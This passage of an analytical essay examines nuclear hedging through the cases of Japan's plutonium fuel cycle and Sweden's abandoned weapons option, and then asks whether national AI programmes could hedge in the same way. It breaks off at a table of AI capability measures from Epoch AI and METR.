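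This is a good answer for historians, but it helps less with a current programme, because Levite's method depends on high-quality primary records, which governments tend to release decades later. His warning also applies to hedging. If analysts once mistook energy programmes for weapons programmes, they can just as easily mistake them for hedges.

Sagan concluded in 2010 that any general measure of nuclear latency was likely to be "a chimera". Shaw credits Narang with avoiding this problem by asking how states pursue weapons instead of how quickly they could build them. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang ignores technical choices, such as whether to use uranium or plutonium, and sorts states by what their governments want from the programme. He argues in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* that hedging is a meaningful category that has been "written out of the proliferation literature".

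His approach works well for insurance and hard hedgers, because they leave evidence beyond their nuclear plants. An insurance hedger has to let its protector know that it might build a bomb if abandoned, since the warning is part of the strategy. For a hard hedger, historians can find a domestic debate about weapons and often some weapons research.

Technical hedging is much weaker. The state faces no acute threat and makes no explicit claim to a weapons option, so it differs very little from a country that just has nuclear power. Thompson describes a technical hedger as having peaceful nuclear capabilities but no clear ambition to acquire weapons. Canada, which had latency without hedging, fits that description, so calling it a technical hedger adds no information beyond calling it latent.

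The theory is also hard to test. Thompson wants to check Narang's classifications against public data on alliances and military disputes, because evidence about weapons research is usually secret. These data can show whether a state was threatened or protected. But Narang uses threats and protection to predict a state's strategy, so a researcher who also uses them to identify the strategy will find the theory confirmed whether or not it is true. A fair test needs separate evidence of what the government was doing, such as cabinet papers or research budgets.

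Switzer also argues that a state's behaviour depends on whether it believes its protector will fight, and that a signed treaty is poor evidence of that belief. He adds that Narang has no general theory of how a domestic consensus forms. This objection is more serious, because consensus separates a state that is building a bomb from a hard hedger. Narang can explain Swiss restraint by the lack of agreement in Switzerland, but he can't predict when agreement will come.

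Shaw also notes that Narang studies only states that seriously explored nuclear weapons. His theory therefore can't explain why most countries never considered them, even when they had invested heavily in nuclear technology. The term "hedging" is best reserved for cases where evidence beyond the technology itself shows that a government deliberately kept the option of building weapons open. Japan and Sweden both meet that standard.

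### What AI would have to share with a nuclear hedge

The same standard is useful for AI. A country with data centres and good engineers has some latent capacity to build advanced models, but that alone doesn't make it a hedger. The most natural candidates are followers that seek the "AI latency" Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend for Europe. They resemble insurance hedgers, except that they rely on a foreign supplier of models rather than a military protector. A pause agreement could produce similar hedging, with each party prepared to resume development if another cheated. A leading developer that holds back because its own people disagree about the danger looks more like a hard hedger.

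For the nuclear model to describe any of these cases well, the AI programme would need most of the following features:

- Capability grows gradually, through steps that are useful in themselves, and no single step amounts to a decision to go all the way.
- There is a recognisable line that the developer or government could cross and hasn't. A hedger has to be stopping short of something.
- The work has an ordinary purpose that outsiders cannot easily disprove, so that the same activity is consistent with several intentions.
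- The remaining path is short enough to complete after a crisis begins, and it stays short while the programme waits.
- Waiting is worth more than either finishing or giving up. The option must bring some security or bargaining power, and a rival must not be able to destroy it or make it worthless in the meantime.

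## Japan: a full nuclear fuel cycle and no bomb

Japan is the only state without nuclear weapons that has industrial plants both for enriching uranium and for reprocessing used fuel. Its parliament first funded nuclear research in 1954, and the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 restricted this work to peaceful purposes. The country has very little oil, gas or uranium, so its planners wanted to get as much energy as possible from imported fuel. Power stations would burn uranium, a reprocessing plant would recover plutonium from the used fuel, and fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume, would run on that plutonium. This plan required most of the plants that a bomb programme would need.

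Japan's first commercial nuclear power station opened at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, in 1966. It used a British design related to the reactors that made plutonium for Britain's own weapons. *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treats the choice of reactor as an early sign of military ambition. But the article also says that Matsutarō Shōriki, the first head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, chose the British reactor because he was desperate for results and would not wait for an American one.

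### Washington and the Tokai plant

Japan began building a reprocessing plant at Tokai in 1971, and it was almost ready to start when Jimmy Carter became US president in 1977. In 1974 India had exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Carter wanted to stop reprocessing from spreading, so he deferred it indefinitely in the United States and pressed other countries to follow. He had leverage over Japan because its reactors burned American fuel, which Japan could not reprocess without US consent.

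Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda's government argued that a country with no oil could not give up plutonium. In September 1977 Japan and the United States agreed on a trial. Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years, and Japan would postpone building a plant to convert the plutonium into a form suitable for fuel. Washington later extended the permission several times. Japanese engineers eventually adopted a process that mixes the plutonium with an equal quantity of uranium, so the finished powder is not pure plutonium oxide.

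A new agreement, in force from 1988, replaced these case-by-case approvals with advance consent for thirty years. Japanese utilities could now plan a much larger plant without fearing that a later US president would stop it. The agreement has continued automatically since 2018, but either government can end it with six months' notice.

Japan added the other parts gradually. An enrichment plant opened in 1992 at Rokkasho, in the far north of the main island. The space programme had put its first satellite into orbit in 1970 on a solid-fuel rocket, a type that armies prefer for missiles because crews can store it ready to fire. The M-V rocket, which flew from 1997 to 2006, was heavier than any solid-fuel missile the United States has deployed. A space launcher would still need more work to become a missile, because a warhead has to survive re-entry and land near its target. Japan did some of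 that work when its Hayabusa probe returned a capsule from an asteroid in 2010.

### The plutonium and the unfinished plant

Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to Japan's Cabinet Office in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Only 9.9 tonnes were in Japan. The rest was in Britain (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), where Japanese utilities had sent used fuel for reprocessing. The total did not change during 2025, because no Japanese plant separated any plutonium and no reactor burned any. The amount inside Japan rose by 1.3 tonnes when fresh fuel arrived from France for the Takahama power station. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, the other states without nuclear weapons that report under the same guidelines, hold almost none.

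The Tokai plant is now being dismantled, and its successor at Rokkasho has yet to open. Jiji Press, in *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), counts 27 postponements since construction began in 1993. Faulty equipment caused the early delays, and stricter safety rules after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused many of the later ones. The plant was originally due to be completed in 1997 and is now due in March 2027. In May 2026 the governor of Aomori, where the plant stands, said that it would "definitely be delayed" again, while the government insisted that the date was unchanged. The operator also wants to complete the plant before proving that the furnace for its most radioactive waste works, and the safety regulator may not allow it.

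Rokkasho would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at its design capacity (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*). Its operator plans to separate 0.6 tonnes in the year to March 2028, rising to 3.2 tonnes a year by the year to March 2031 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*).

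The government's policy since 2018 has been to reduce the plutonium stockpile. But the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects it to grow to as much as 45 tonnes by March 2029, because new plutonium will take about four years to reach a power station as fuel. The commission calls the increase temporary. Whether it proves temporary depends on reactors burning the fuel, and only four currently use it.

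### The case that Japan was hedging

The best evidence comes from the years after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. Eisaku Satō, who became prime minister a month later, told the American ambassador that if a neighbour had nuclear weapons it was common sense to have them too. His government then commissioned a secret study of the technology and cost of a Japanese bomb and its effect on diplomacy and defence. A group of academics delivered it in two parts, in 1968 and 1970.

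They advised against a weapons programme because they thought the American deterrent was enough, that Japan's crowded cities made it extremely vulnerable to nuclear attack, and that a programme would isolate the country. This shows only that the government seriously considered the option and received good reasons to decline, though some people cite the study as a sign of nuclear ambition.

The advice in a foreign ministry planning paper of September 1969 is closer to a hedge, and almost defines the term. The paper proposed that Japan should have no nuclear weapons for the time being, whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the translation that Global Times quotes, officials should take care "to maintain always and not to restrict the economic and technological potential" to make them.

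A committee of officials wrote the paper and the cabinet never adopted it, which limits how much it proves. The fuel plan was also more than a decade old by then, so the paper cannot explain why Japan started on plutonium. It could explain why Japan fought so hard to keep its plutonium programme in 1977, but Fukuda's energy argument explains that equally well. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976. Some read the delay as reluctance to give up the option of building a bomb, though Japanese negotiators also spent part of that time seeking inspection terms as favourable as Western Europe's.

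Politicians have since made the point more openly. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued in 2011 that Japan did not need nuclear weapons but should keep its reactors, because the ability to make a warhead quickly was a tacit deterrent. In 2012 parliament added national security to the purposes listed in the Atomic Energy Basic Act, which the government said referred to preventing the misuse of nuclear material. By 2011 the plants had existed for decades, so Ishiba may have found a strategic use for plants that others had built for electricity. But leaders who keep the plants partly to preserve the option of a bomb are hedging, whatever the founders intended. This is roughly why Narang classes Japan as an insurance hedger, a protected state that prepares for the loss of its protector.

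### The case that it was not

The government still justifies the fuel cycle on grounds of energy security, as it did in the 1950s. Its annual white paper made that case for reusing fuel in June 2026 and cited worries about the Middle East, Jiji Press reported in *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026). Japan has restarted 15 reactors since the 2011 disaster. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* attributes the policy of making maximum use of existing plants partly to the electricity demand expected from AI data centres.

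But Japan's original reason for wanting plutonium, to fuel breeder reactors, has largely disappeared. Its prototype breeder, Monju, leaked sodium coolant in 1995 and rarely ran afterwards, and the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. Without breeders, plutonium mostly replaces cheaper uranium in ordinary reactors. A critic can fairly ask why Japan would spend thirty years on a reprocessing plant whose main product it struggles to use.

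Industrial interests can explain Japan's commitment to reprocessing without reference to weapons. In *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), the International Panel on Fissile Materials explains that utilities must pay a reprocessing fee each year whether or not the Rokkasho plant runs, and that they pass the cost to their customers. The operator therefore does not bear the cost of its delays. Aomori prefecture also agreed to store used fuel only on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. If the project ended, Aomori could demand that the utilities take the fuel back, and some reactors would run out of storage space and have to stop.

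Other facts also fit poorly with a strong wish for a bomb. More than three-quarters of Japan's plutonium is in Europe, where the government could not get it quickly. In 2016 Japan shipped 331 kilograms of plutonium from a research facility to the United States. Much of it was weapons grade and better suited to a bomb than anything from Japan's power stations, so a committed hedger would have wanted to keep it. International inspectors have full access to the declared plants, and Japan's Cabinet Office reports that in June 2026 they again found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity.

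Japan's public promise not to build a bomb is weaker evidence of its intentions than it looks. In 1967 Satō announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which say that Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed the principles in 1971 but never made them law. Satō privately called the policy nonsense, and in 1968 he made it depend on continued American protection. The principles have lasted mainly because voters like them. Any government that wanted a bomb would have to break a promise that every cabinet since 1967 has repeated.

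### Who could say no

Jacques Hymans thinks this debate pays too much attention to what prime ministers want. His 2011 article on Japan in *International Security* focuses instead on veto players, the people or groups who must agree before a policy can change. In the mid-1950s a few politicians could decide Japan's nuclear policy. Later, rival ministries, private utilities and the governors of prefectures with nuclear plants all gained a say. Hymans argues that a prime minister who wanted a bomb could not get one, because too many of them would have to cooperate.

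Hymans's argument also explains why Japan has not stopped reprocessing, because the people who could block a bomb can also block the cancellation of the Rokkasho plant. Events since 2011 mostly support him. Japan created an independent safety regulator in 2012, which added another body with a veto, and its review has helped delay Rokkasho for years even though the cabinet wants the plant open. If Hymans is right, we can infer little from a large stock of plutonium about whether the government could use it.

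His argument is less convincing for an emergency. Governors and utilities have their power over commercial plants, through local consent and licences, and parliament could override both in a war. The government might not need the utilities' plutonium. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state research body, holds 3.9 tonnes of plutonium at its fuel fabrication facility, and a bomb takes a few kilograms. The main obstacles would then be public opinion and the agency's scientists. Both are serious, but a prime minister might overcome them after, say, a nuclear attack on South Korea.

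### Overnight, or five years?

Estimates of how quickly Japan could build a weapon range from almost no time to several years. As US vice-president in 2016, Joe Biden said he had warned China's leader that Japan could do it "virtually overnight". In 1977, Albert Wohlstetter's team estimated that it would take up to a year. According to an internal Japanese government document that the *Sankei* newspaper reported in 2006, a prototype warhead would take three to five years and cost 200 to 300 billion yen (about two billion dollars).

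Much of the gap arises because people mean different things by a weapon. A crude device that works once is easier to build than a warhead light enough for a missile, and a force that could survive a first strike from China would take far more work than either. Biden was making a diplomatic point and did not say which he meant, while the Japanese officials had to estimate the cost of a real programme. Japan also has no obvious place to test a device, so engineers would have to trust an untested design or spend longer on experiments with conventional explosives.

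Specialists also disagree about whether Japan's plutonium is suitable for a bomb. According to the Cabinet Office, about two-thirds of the stock in Japan consists of isotopes that fission readily, whereas weapons-grade plutonium is more than 90 percent plutonium-239. The other isotopes give off heat and stray neutrons, and the neutrons can start the chain reaction too early, losing most of the explosive yield. Some Japanese experts have concluded that the material is unsuitable. The American government disagrees and says that it successfully tested a device containing reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, though it has never published the exact composition. Analysts who accept the American view can estimate how long Japan would take to build a bomb by assuming that it already has the material, while those who think it would need weapons-grade plutonium have to add a new reactor and years of work.

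A short estimate of how long Japan would need to build a bomb also assumes that the government has decided to build one, the scientists are willing and nobody goes to court. Even if Hymans agreed with every technical detail of that estimate, he would add years for political, scientific and legal resistance, or say that the project would never start.

Counts of possible warheads have the same problem. Global Times calculates that 44.4 tonnes would be enough for about 5,500 warheads, or roughly eight kilograms each, the quantity the IAEA uses for one bomb. Leaving out the plutonium in Britain and France reduces the count to about 1,240. Even this number is little help in estimating how quickly Japan could build a bomb, since the difficulty is in making the first one.

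### American protection and the debate under Takaichi

The United States has promised to defend Japan under a security treaty since 1960, and in 1965 President Lyndon Johnson assured Satō that this included nuclear protection. This promise gives Japan less reason to build a bomb. Building one could also cause Japan to lose its ally, and the United States could demand the return of nuclear material and equipment it had supplied.

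The American guarantee makes Japan's intentions harder to read. While it holds, a Japan that has never wanted a bomb and a Japan that is keeping the option to build one would behave in much the same way. The two should behave differently once Tokyo begins to doubt its ally, and it has now begun to, at least in part.

Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025 and ordered a revision of Japan's main security documents. In December a security adviser in her office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government replied that its policy had not changed. In July 2026 Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi called for open debate about the role of nuclear weapons in Japan's defence. *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says* (Johnson, 2026) notes that serving ministers rarely call for this.

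Takaichi herself has been careful. On the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, she said her government "firmly maintains as a policy direction" the three non-nuclear principles (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles*). In October she told parliament there was "still room for discussion" about how the new documents would word them (Xinhua, *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles*, 2026).

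Her government is considering changing only the third principle, the ban on entry. Global Times' *LDP floats nuclear-powered submarine plan, sparking concerns over Japan's remilitarization* cites a Kyodo News report that by late November the draft kept all three principles but added an exception to let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. These would be American weapons. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that in a 2024 book Takaichi wanted to keep the bans on possession and production, but thought the ban on entry could become an obstacle in an extreme crisis.

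Such an exception would also have precedents. In 1969 Satō secretly agreed with President Richard Nixon that American nuclear weapons could return to Okinawa in an emergency. In 2010 Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada told parliament that a future government might have to decide whether to allow them into Japan if the country's survival required it. The draft would make that position written policy.

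The same draft goes further and commits the government to consider nuclear-powered submarines. These would not carry nuclear weapons, but they would give Japan its first military use for enriched uranium. Officials are also considering dropping the principles from the preamble to the arms export rules, which worries some in the ruling coalition (UA.News, *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules*).

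Voters mostly oppose changing the principles, though the margin varies by poll. An *Asahi* survey in April 2026 found 75 percent for keeping them and 21 percent for revising them. The Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ cites an August poll by the broadcaster NHK, with 59 percent for keeping them, and a *Nikkei* poll from December 2025, with 46 percent for keeping them and 39 percent for a review. The government planned to finish the new documents by the end of December 2026.

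So far, Japan has responded to doubts about American protection by trying to bind the United States more closely to its defense, much as West Germany did when it asked for American weapons on its soil. This is some evidence that Japan values the American guarantee more than the option to build a bomb. It is not proof, because an insurance hedger would also try to repair the guarantee before relying on its own resources.

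### The same figures, two readings

China bases its complaints about Japan on Japan's own statistics. In October 2026 Dai Huaicheng, secretary general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, said the official stockpile of 44.4 tonnes of plutonium was enough in theory for several thousand warheads, according to 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. Tokyo publishes the same total to reassure other countries that it has nothing to hide. Because the two sides disagree about the stockpile's purpose and not its size, more precise measurement would not settle the argument. The 1969 paper is more direct evidence of Japan's intentions, but the foreign ministry did not release it until 2010.

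Japan's ability to build a bomb grew out of decisions made in 1955, 1971, 1977, 1988 and 1993 about other matters, such as how to save uranium or whether to let a fuel plant open. A country that builds data centres and trains engineers for the sake of its economy could come within reach of advanced AI in the same way. Its rivals could count its chips correctly and still disagree about what they were for, and the documents that might settle the disagreement could stay secret for forty years.

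## Sweden: a weapons programme kept as an option, then given up

Unlike Japan's cabinets, which never adopted a policy of keeping a nuclear option open, Sweden's government adopted one publicly. From 1958 its ministers argued that it was too early to decide for or against a Swedish bomb, and parliament supported them for several years.

*Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), by the historian Thomas Jonter, is the fullest account of the technical work. The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate paid him to search the defence research archives because it wanted to show international inspectors that the work had stopped. The inspectorate therefore had a stake in the result, but Jonter contradicts the government's earlier inquiry on an important point.

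### Plutonium from civilian reactors

On 17 August 1945, eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Swedish military asked scientists at the new National Defence Research Institute what they knew about the atomic bomb. The scientists' main task was to find out how Sweden could protect itself, but from the start they also studied how to build a bomb. That December Gustaf Ljunggren, the head of the chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and get plutonium for bombs as a by-product. The United States had done the reverse, building reactors to make plutonium for bombs, with civilian nuclear energy as a by-product.

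In 1947 the government and 24 private companies set up AB Atomenergi to develop nuclear power. In 1949 AB Atomenergi and the defence institute agreed to share their research, and the company promised to make its resources available to the institute in a serious military situation.

The engineers chose reactors that use heavy water, which slows neutrons but absorbs few of them, so the reactors can run on natural uranium. In *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden*, Jonter explains that Sweden had large deposits of low-grade uranium and could not count on buying enriched fuel, because the United States restricted its sale. To make weapons-grade plutonium in such a reactor, operators have to replace the fuel often, before too much plutonium-240 builds up. In 1957 the institute's planners set a limit of 2 percent plutonium-240.

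A reactor built only to make plutonium would have been simpler, and AB Atomenergi recommended one in January 1958 because frequent fuel changes would disrupt a power station. But civilian reactors made it cheaper to put off the decision on weapons. Torsten Magnusson, who led the institute's physics department, had pointed out in 1955 that most of the money, experience and plants would still be useful for civilian energy if Sweden decided against weapons.

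By then Magnusson was planning a weapon weighing about 100 kilograms that needed about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Five years earlier he had thought a bomb probably needed 15 to 30 kilograms.

Jonter argues that Sweden achieved latent capability in 1955, two years before the date Stephen Meyer gives. This is doubtful, because Magnusson thought a bomb would take eight to ten years, or perhaps two years less if the work went faster, while Meyer allowed only six years even for a country with no nuclear infrastructure. Jonter accepts that the objection has some force, but thinks Sweden's engineers would have beaten Magnusson's estimate if parliament had ordered a bomb.

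### Erlander postpones the decision

Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed a Swedish bomb. That year the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons, chiefly for use against an invasion. The Conservatives wanted the bomb, the Liberals leaned towards it, the Centre Party had no position, and the governing Social Democrats split (Jonter, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, 2019, adapted from his 2016 book *The Key to Nuclear Restraint*).

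Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, had studied physics and at first favoured a Swedish bomb. Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, became its strongest opponent. In February 1956 Erlander asked the party board to put off the decision. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technology, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The board agreed to wait until 1958, but Thorsson and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström walked out in protest.

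Postponement gave both sides something. Supporters could continue the technical preparations, while opponents had time to campaign.

### Protection research and "freedom of action"

In July 1958 the defence institute completed plans for two research programmes for the politicians to choose between. The device programme would have employed 395 people, cost about 120 million kronor by 1965 and produced a prototype weapon in 1966. The protection programme needed 283 people and about 100 million kronor. Its researchers would study the effects of an enemy's nuclear weapons so that the armed forces could choose suitable tactics and design better tanks and fortifications.

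Parliament chose the protection programme, which would cost five-sixths as much as the bomb programme it rejected. The costs were close partly because protection research and weapons research overlap. To predict the blast and radiation from an enemy shell, a physicist has to understand roughly how the shell works. The protection programme also included making plutonium, though not necessarily of weapons grade.

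Erlander's government defended the choice by saying the technology was not advanced enough for a final decision, so Sweden could wait a few years and keep its "freedom of action". The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed. The Conservatives still wanted tactical nuclear weapons but did not demand an immediate decision. The bill ruled out research "aimed directly at the design of atomic weapons" unless parliament later approved it.

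This required the defence institute to be ready in case parliament chose a bomb, but barred it from the research that would make it ready. In December 1959 a Social Democratic committee with members from both sides of the dispute admitted that nobody could draw a clear line between protection research and design research. It recommended broader protection research and saw no need to decide on design research before 1963.

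In 1960 Defence Minister Sven Andersson refused the institute's request for 5.6 million kronor to gather information for designing a weapon. He agreed that the rules were too narrow, and the government widened them. But its instructions that May still banned research "directed towards producing basic technical and economic information" for making or testing nuclear weapons.

The institute and its partners nevertheless did a good deal of weapons-related work in these years:

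- AB Atomenergi gave the institute detailed plans for a Swedish plutonium factory, including costs and staffing.
- The aircraft company SAAB studied a ground-based missile that could carry a nuclear weapon, after the institute had supplied the dimensions of a 50-kiloton device.
- When the army's commander asked how small a nuclear shell could be, the institute told him that a 15-centimetre gun could fire one.
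- A group appointed to advise the Supreme Commander, with close help from the institute, produced the most thorough study so far in February 1962. It planned for 100 tactical weapons and recommended that Sweden acquire them if international efforts to ban nuclear weapons failed.

From the 1962/63 budget year, the government left the ban out of its instructions. Jonter suspects that ministers did not want to ask parliament for broader powers because opposition to a Swedish bomb had grown and they might have lost.

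In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson accused a small inner circle of hiding a bomb project from parliament and the public. A government inquiry under Olof Forssberg concluded in 1987 that the institute had always stayed within the rules. Jonter thinks Larsson exaggerated, partly because parliament's defence committee had the right to see the secret papers, but he concludes that the institute broke the rules on a few occasions.

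Jonter's clearest example is the plutonium factory. He considers the defence that the institute was working for the Supreme Commander, who was not bound by the ban, but says that the ban had little purpose if this defence is valid. Forssberg's conclusion is hard to accept in this case, because protecting Sweden from a nuclear attack did not require knowing what it would cost to produce its own plutonium.

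A government that let AI developers build dangerous models only to learn how to defend against them would face the same difficulty. The work would also prepare it to use such models, so a rule based on purpose would be hard to enforce.

### A bomb that stayed years away

For all this preparation, Swedish planners did not expect to get a bomb quickly.

| Date of estimate | Expected first weapon |
|---|---|
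| 1948 | In about eight years, probably longer |
| 1955 | In eight to ten years, perhaps two fewer with a faster effort |
| 1958 | In 1966, if Sweden decided by July 1959 |
| 1962 | In 1972, or 1968–69 if Sweden ordered heavy water at once |
| 1965 | Five and a half years after a decision |

Over seventeen years, the estimated time Sweden would need to build a weapon fell from more than eight years to five and a half. The scientists had learned a great deal about weapon design, but Sweden still had no reprocessing plant and too little heavy water available for weapons. The programme also planned to get its plutonium from civilian power reactors, so every delay in the reactors delayed the plutonium.

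Other estimates are shorter. Larsson thought that Sweden in 1965 was six months from a bomb. Jonter rejects this but says that Sweden could probably have built one within two years. That is also hard to reconcile with military planners' 1961 estimate that a reprocessing plant alone would take four years. In *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010), Jonter prefers the more cautious phrase "within a few years".

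Bergenäs, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, goes further than Jonter, saying that Sweden had finished building its plutonium-production reactors by the late 1950s. But the first heavy-water power station, at Ågesta near Stockholm, did not start until 1963, and it lacked the equipment to refuel while running. The second, at Marviken, never went into operation. The defence institute used only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in its whole history, roughly a ninth of what Magnusson thought one bomb would need.

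### Cheap American fuel

In the late 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium. Buyers had to promise not to use it for weapons and to accept inspections. In 1959 Swedish experts calculated that uranium from the country's own shale would cost 70 percent more than American supplies. Most members of the government's advisory body still wanted to go ahead with a domestic uranium plant at Ranstad, because they valued self-sufficiency.

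Economics mattered more at Marviken, which the 1962 group had chosen as the best source of plutonium. Defence planners soon learned that its owners would probably fuel it with American enriched uranium to save money, which would bring American inspections and make weapons work impossible. Sweden could have switched to natural uranium later, but this would have been slow, expensive and difficult to hide. American conditions also covered the 26 tons of heavy water at Ågesta that came from the United States, and using it to make bombs would have violated a 1956 agreement.

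In January 1963 the Swedish chemist Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether the low price was a political tactic. Seaborg denied it, then asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb. Rydberg said there was no such programme but that protection research would be useful if Sweden ever wanted one. In 2001 Jonter left open whether Washington had cut the price to stop countries like Sweden, but by 2019 he had concluded that it had.

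By 1965 AB Atomenergi and its industrial partners were planning reactors without regard to weapons. Sweden could still have built a separate plutonium reactor, but it could no longer prepare for a bomb at little extra cost just by developing nuclear power, so the government would have had to start paying to keep the option open.

### The military loses interest

The 1962 group estimated that 100 weapons, with the aircraft, missiles or submarines to carry them, would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor. This was 5 percent of the defence budget over ten years, or 2.7 percent over fifteen. The group thought the armed forces could afford this without large cuts elsewhere.

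The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the money for nuclear weapons, while some air force officers worried that the weapons would take money from their new fighter aircraft. American strategists were also relying less on massive nuclear retaliation, and Swedish planners began to doubt how useful nuclear weapons would be.

Swedish officers also came to believe that the United States would protect their country, although it belonged to no alliance and had no American promise of help. They were right about US policy, since the National Security Council had agreed in 1960 to be prepared to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or United Nations response, if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. Jonter finds no evidence that Washington ever told Stockholm about this decision. RAND's summary of Cole (1994), *Sweden Without the Bomb*, describes the officers' belief as "a most astonishing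 logic".

In 1965 the Supreme Commander did not ask for nuclear weapons, but military planners wanted freedom of action to include design work and stocks of heavy water and uranium, at an expected cost of 50 million kronor. The defence institute requested 6 million for the coming year. The government granted 3 million, which it said was for other research, such as long-term defence planning. Parliament approved this in 1966, and Jonter treats the decision as the practical end of the weapons plans.

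### Which cause mattered most?

Public opinion had turned against the bomb by then. Twenty-one writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition in 1958 that led to a national campaign, which refused to let communists speak for it in case they discredited the cause. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the issue between 1954 and 1959. In a 1957 poll, 40 percent of Swedes supported nuclear weapons and 36 percent opposed them. By 1965, 17 percent supported them and 69 percent opposed them.

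Jonter attributes the outcome to public opposition, American policy and the conflict between civilian nuclear power and freedom of action. In 2010 he also cited stronger international norms against proliferation. In his 2019 article he gives particular credit to Erlander, and finds it hard to imagine the same result without Erlander's "skillful management".

Cole stresses the part defence specialists played in how Sweden approached the decision. He suggests that the best way to keep countries near the threshold from building a bomb may be to make them better nuclear strategists. The officers' loss of interest supports this view. But specialists also wrote the 1962 report, which favoured a bomb if disarmament failed, so expertise was not enough to produce restraint.

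Erlander's delay explains more, though he probably didn't plan the outcome when he first proposed it. In 1957 he began to doubt the case for a bomb, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister that it would make Sweden more vulnerable. A vote in the mid-1950s might have produced a weapons programme. Instead, the delay gave campaigners time to win over voters and the power industry time to switch to American fuel. Sweden is a good example of Levite's argument that buying time is the most important part of a strategy against proliferation.

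### What Sweden dismantled, and when

The government said in its 1968 defence bill that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that August and ratified it in January 1970. In 1970 the institute also turned its nuclear chemistry department into a materials research department, and by 1972 it had closed and decontaminated its plutonium laboratory at Ursvik. It kept tiny amounts of nuclear material for other research, including two grams of plutonium until 1986. It eventually poured its last seven kilograms of heavy water down the drain.

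AB Atomenergi had bought land on the west coast for a reprocessing plant but never built it. Ranstad did not become the large uranium producer its planners had intended, and Ågesta closed in 1974. But protection research continued on a smaller scale, and many weapons researchers moved to disarmament work.

Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, and its nuclear debate since then has mostly concerned its allies' weapons. That May, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said that Sweden might accept allied nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime, though the government saw no need for them in peacetime. France has since offered European allies, including Sweden, a closer role in its nuclear deterrence. An opinion article in International Policy Digest argues that Sweden can be secure without its own arsenal if it builds up its conventional forces and its allies give it credible nuclear guarantees.

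### A hedger, or a state that nearly decided?

The two main datasets differ on whether Sweden had a weapons programme or was only exploring the idea. Of Narang's types of hedger, Sweden best fits the hard hedger, because it had no formal ally and its leaders were divided. If its research counts as a weapons effort, Sweden also fits Levite's category of nuclear reversal, in which a government slows, stops or gives up such an effort.

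Jonter has described the case in different ways. In 2001 he concluded that Sweden had no nuclear weapons programme, because no government had decided to build weapons. The introduction to his 2019 article says that Sweden's leaders "planned to acquire nuclear weapons" early in the Cold War.

Dividing the period makes the disagreement easier to settle. Up to 1952, Jonter finds no sign that the government or the armed forces wanted nuclear weapons, so Sweden was building up latent capability. Between 1954 and 1958, Sweden could have decided for or against the weapons. The military was in favour, the prime minister was sympathetic and the public was almost evenly split. From 1958, Sweden was hedging in the strict sense, because the government deliberately kept the option open. The datasets record neither the change in 1958 nor the effective end in 1966.

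By 1966, Sweden had stopped funding its option to build a bomb. The power industry had chosen its fuel because it was cheap, and the government had turned down a modest research request. No minister had to announce that Sweden would never build a bomb. The country gave up the option in 1968, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

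## Whether AI capability has a line that a state can stop short of

When Sweden gave up the option of building nuclear weapons in 1968, its planners had worked out what a bomb would weigh, what a hundred would cost and when a prototype could be ready, and everybody in the debate knew what owning one would mean. To hedge, a state needs a capability that grows step by step and a definite end point to stop short of. AI capability grows step by step, but it is much less certain that the steps lead to anything as definite as a bomb.

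### Steady averages and sudden gains

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them mostly software tasks and compares the results with the time skilled people need for the same work. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

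| Model (developer) | Date | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
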